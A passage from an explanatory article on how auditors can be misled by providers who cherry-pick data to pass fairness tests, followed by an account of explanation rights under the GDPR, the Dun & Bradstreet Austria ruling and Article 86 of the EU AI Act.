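| US census, public health cover | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| US census, travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The provider reached the usual standard of 0.8 on three of the seven datasets. Two of those were already fairly close to it. In the third, bank account fraud, only about 1 percent of outcomes were positive, so changing a few records was enough. On the other four, the provider could look somewhat fairer but did not reach 0.8.

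Larger samples made deception harder in every case. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors require large samples, combine several tests and avoid letting the provider choose the records. However, the authority in their study had the complete data and could have calculated the true ratio directly, so the tests would be more useful as evidence that the provider had tried to deceive the auditor. The tests would also fail if the provider falsified the full data.

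### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under Article 15, people subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 also lets them contest such decisions and ask for a human to intervene. If a bank employee had made the decision about Mr Smith and only consulted the model, these rights might not help him.

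In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice explained what Article 15 requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

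The words "actually applied" refer to the real model, so a bank that explained an invented one would break the rule, however plausible the explanation. But the example the Court gave is a counterfactual explanation, which still lets a provider cherry-pick which factors to mention. It is unclear whether the Court would accept a true statement about Mr Smith's income that left out his age.

The Austrian court had also asked whether the information must let a person check that the decision was based on it. The ruling does not prescribe a way to check this. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An official could therefore examine the model, but would still have to confirm that it was the one the company had used.

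Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must give the explanation, but a bank that bought its model from another company might not know how the model works.

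Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role, but not access to the model or proof that the explanation matches it. Other parts of the Act require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and let authorities demand a system's source code if other ways of checking it have failed. An auditor could use the logs as a second source, although the bank itself would keep them.

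The Act as passed in 2024 set Article 86 to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until as late as 2 December 2027. The proposal would delay the rules that classify systems as high-risk and require logs, but not Article 86. On that timetable, a bank could argue in late 2026 that Article 86 did not yet cover any of its systems, so Mr Smith's safer claim would be under the GDPR.
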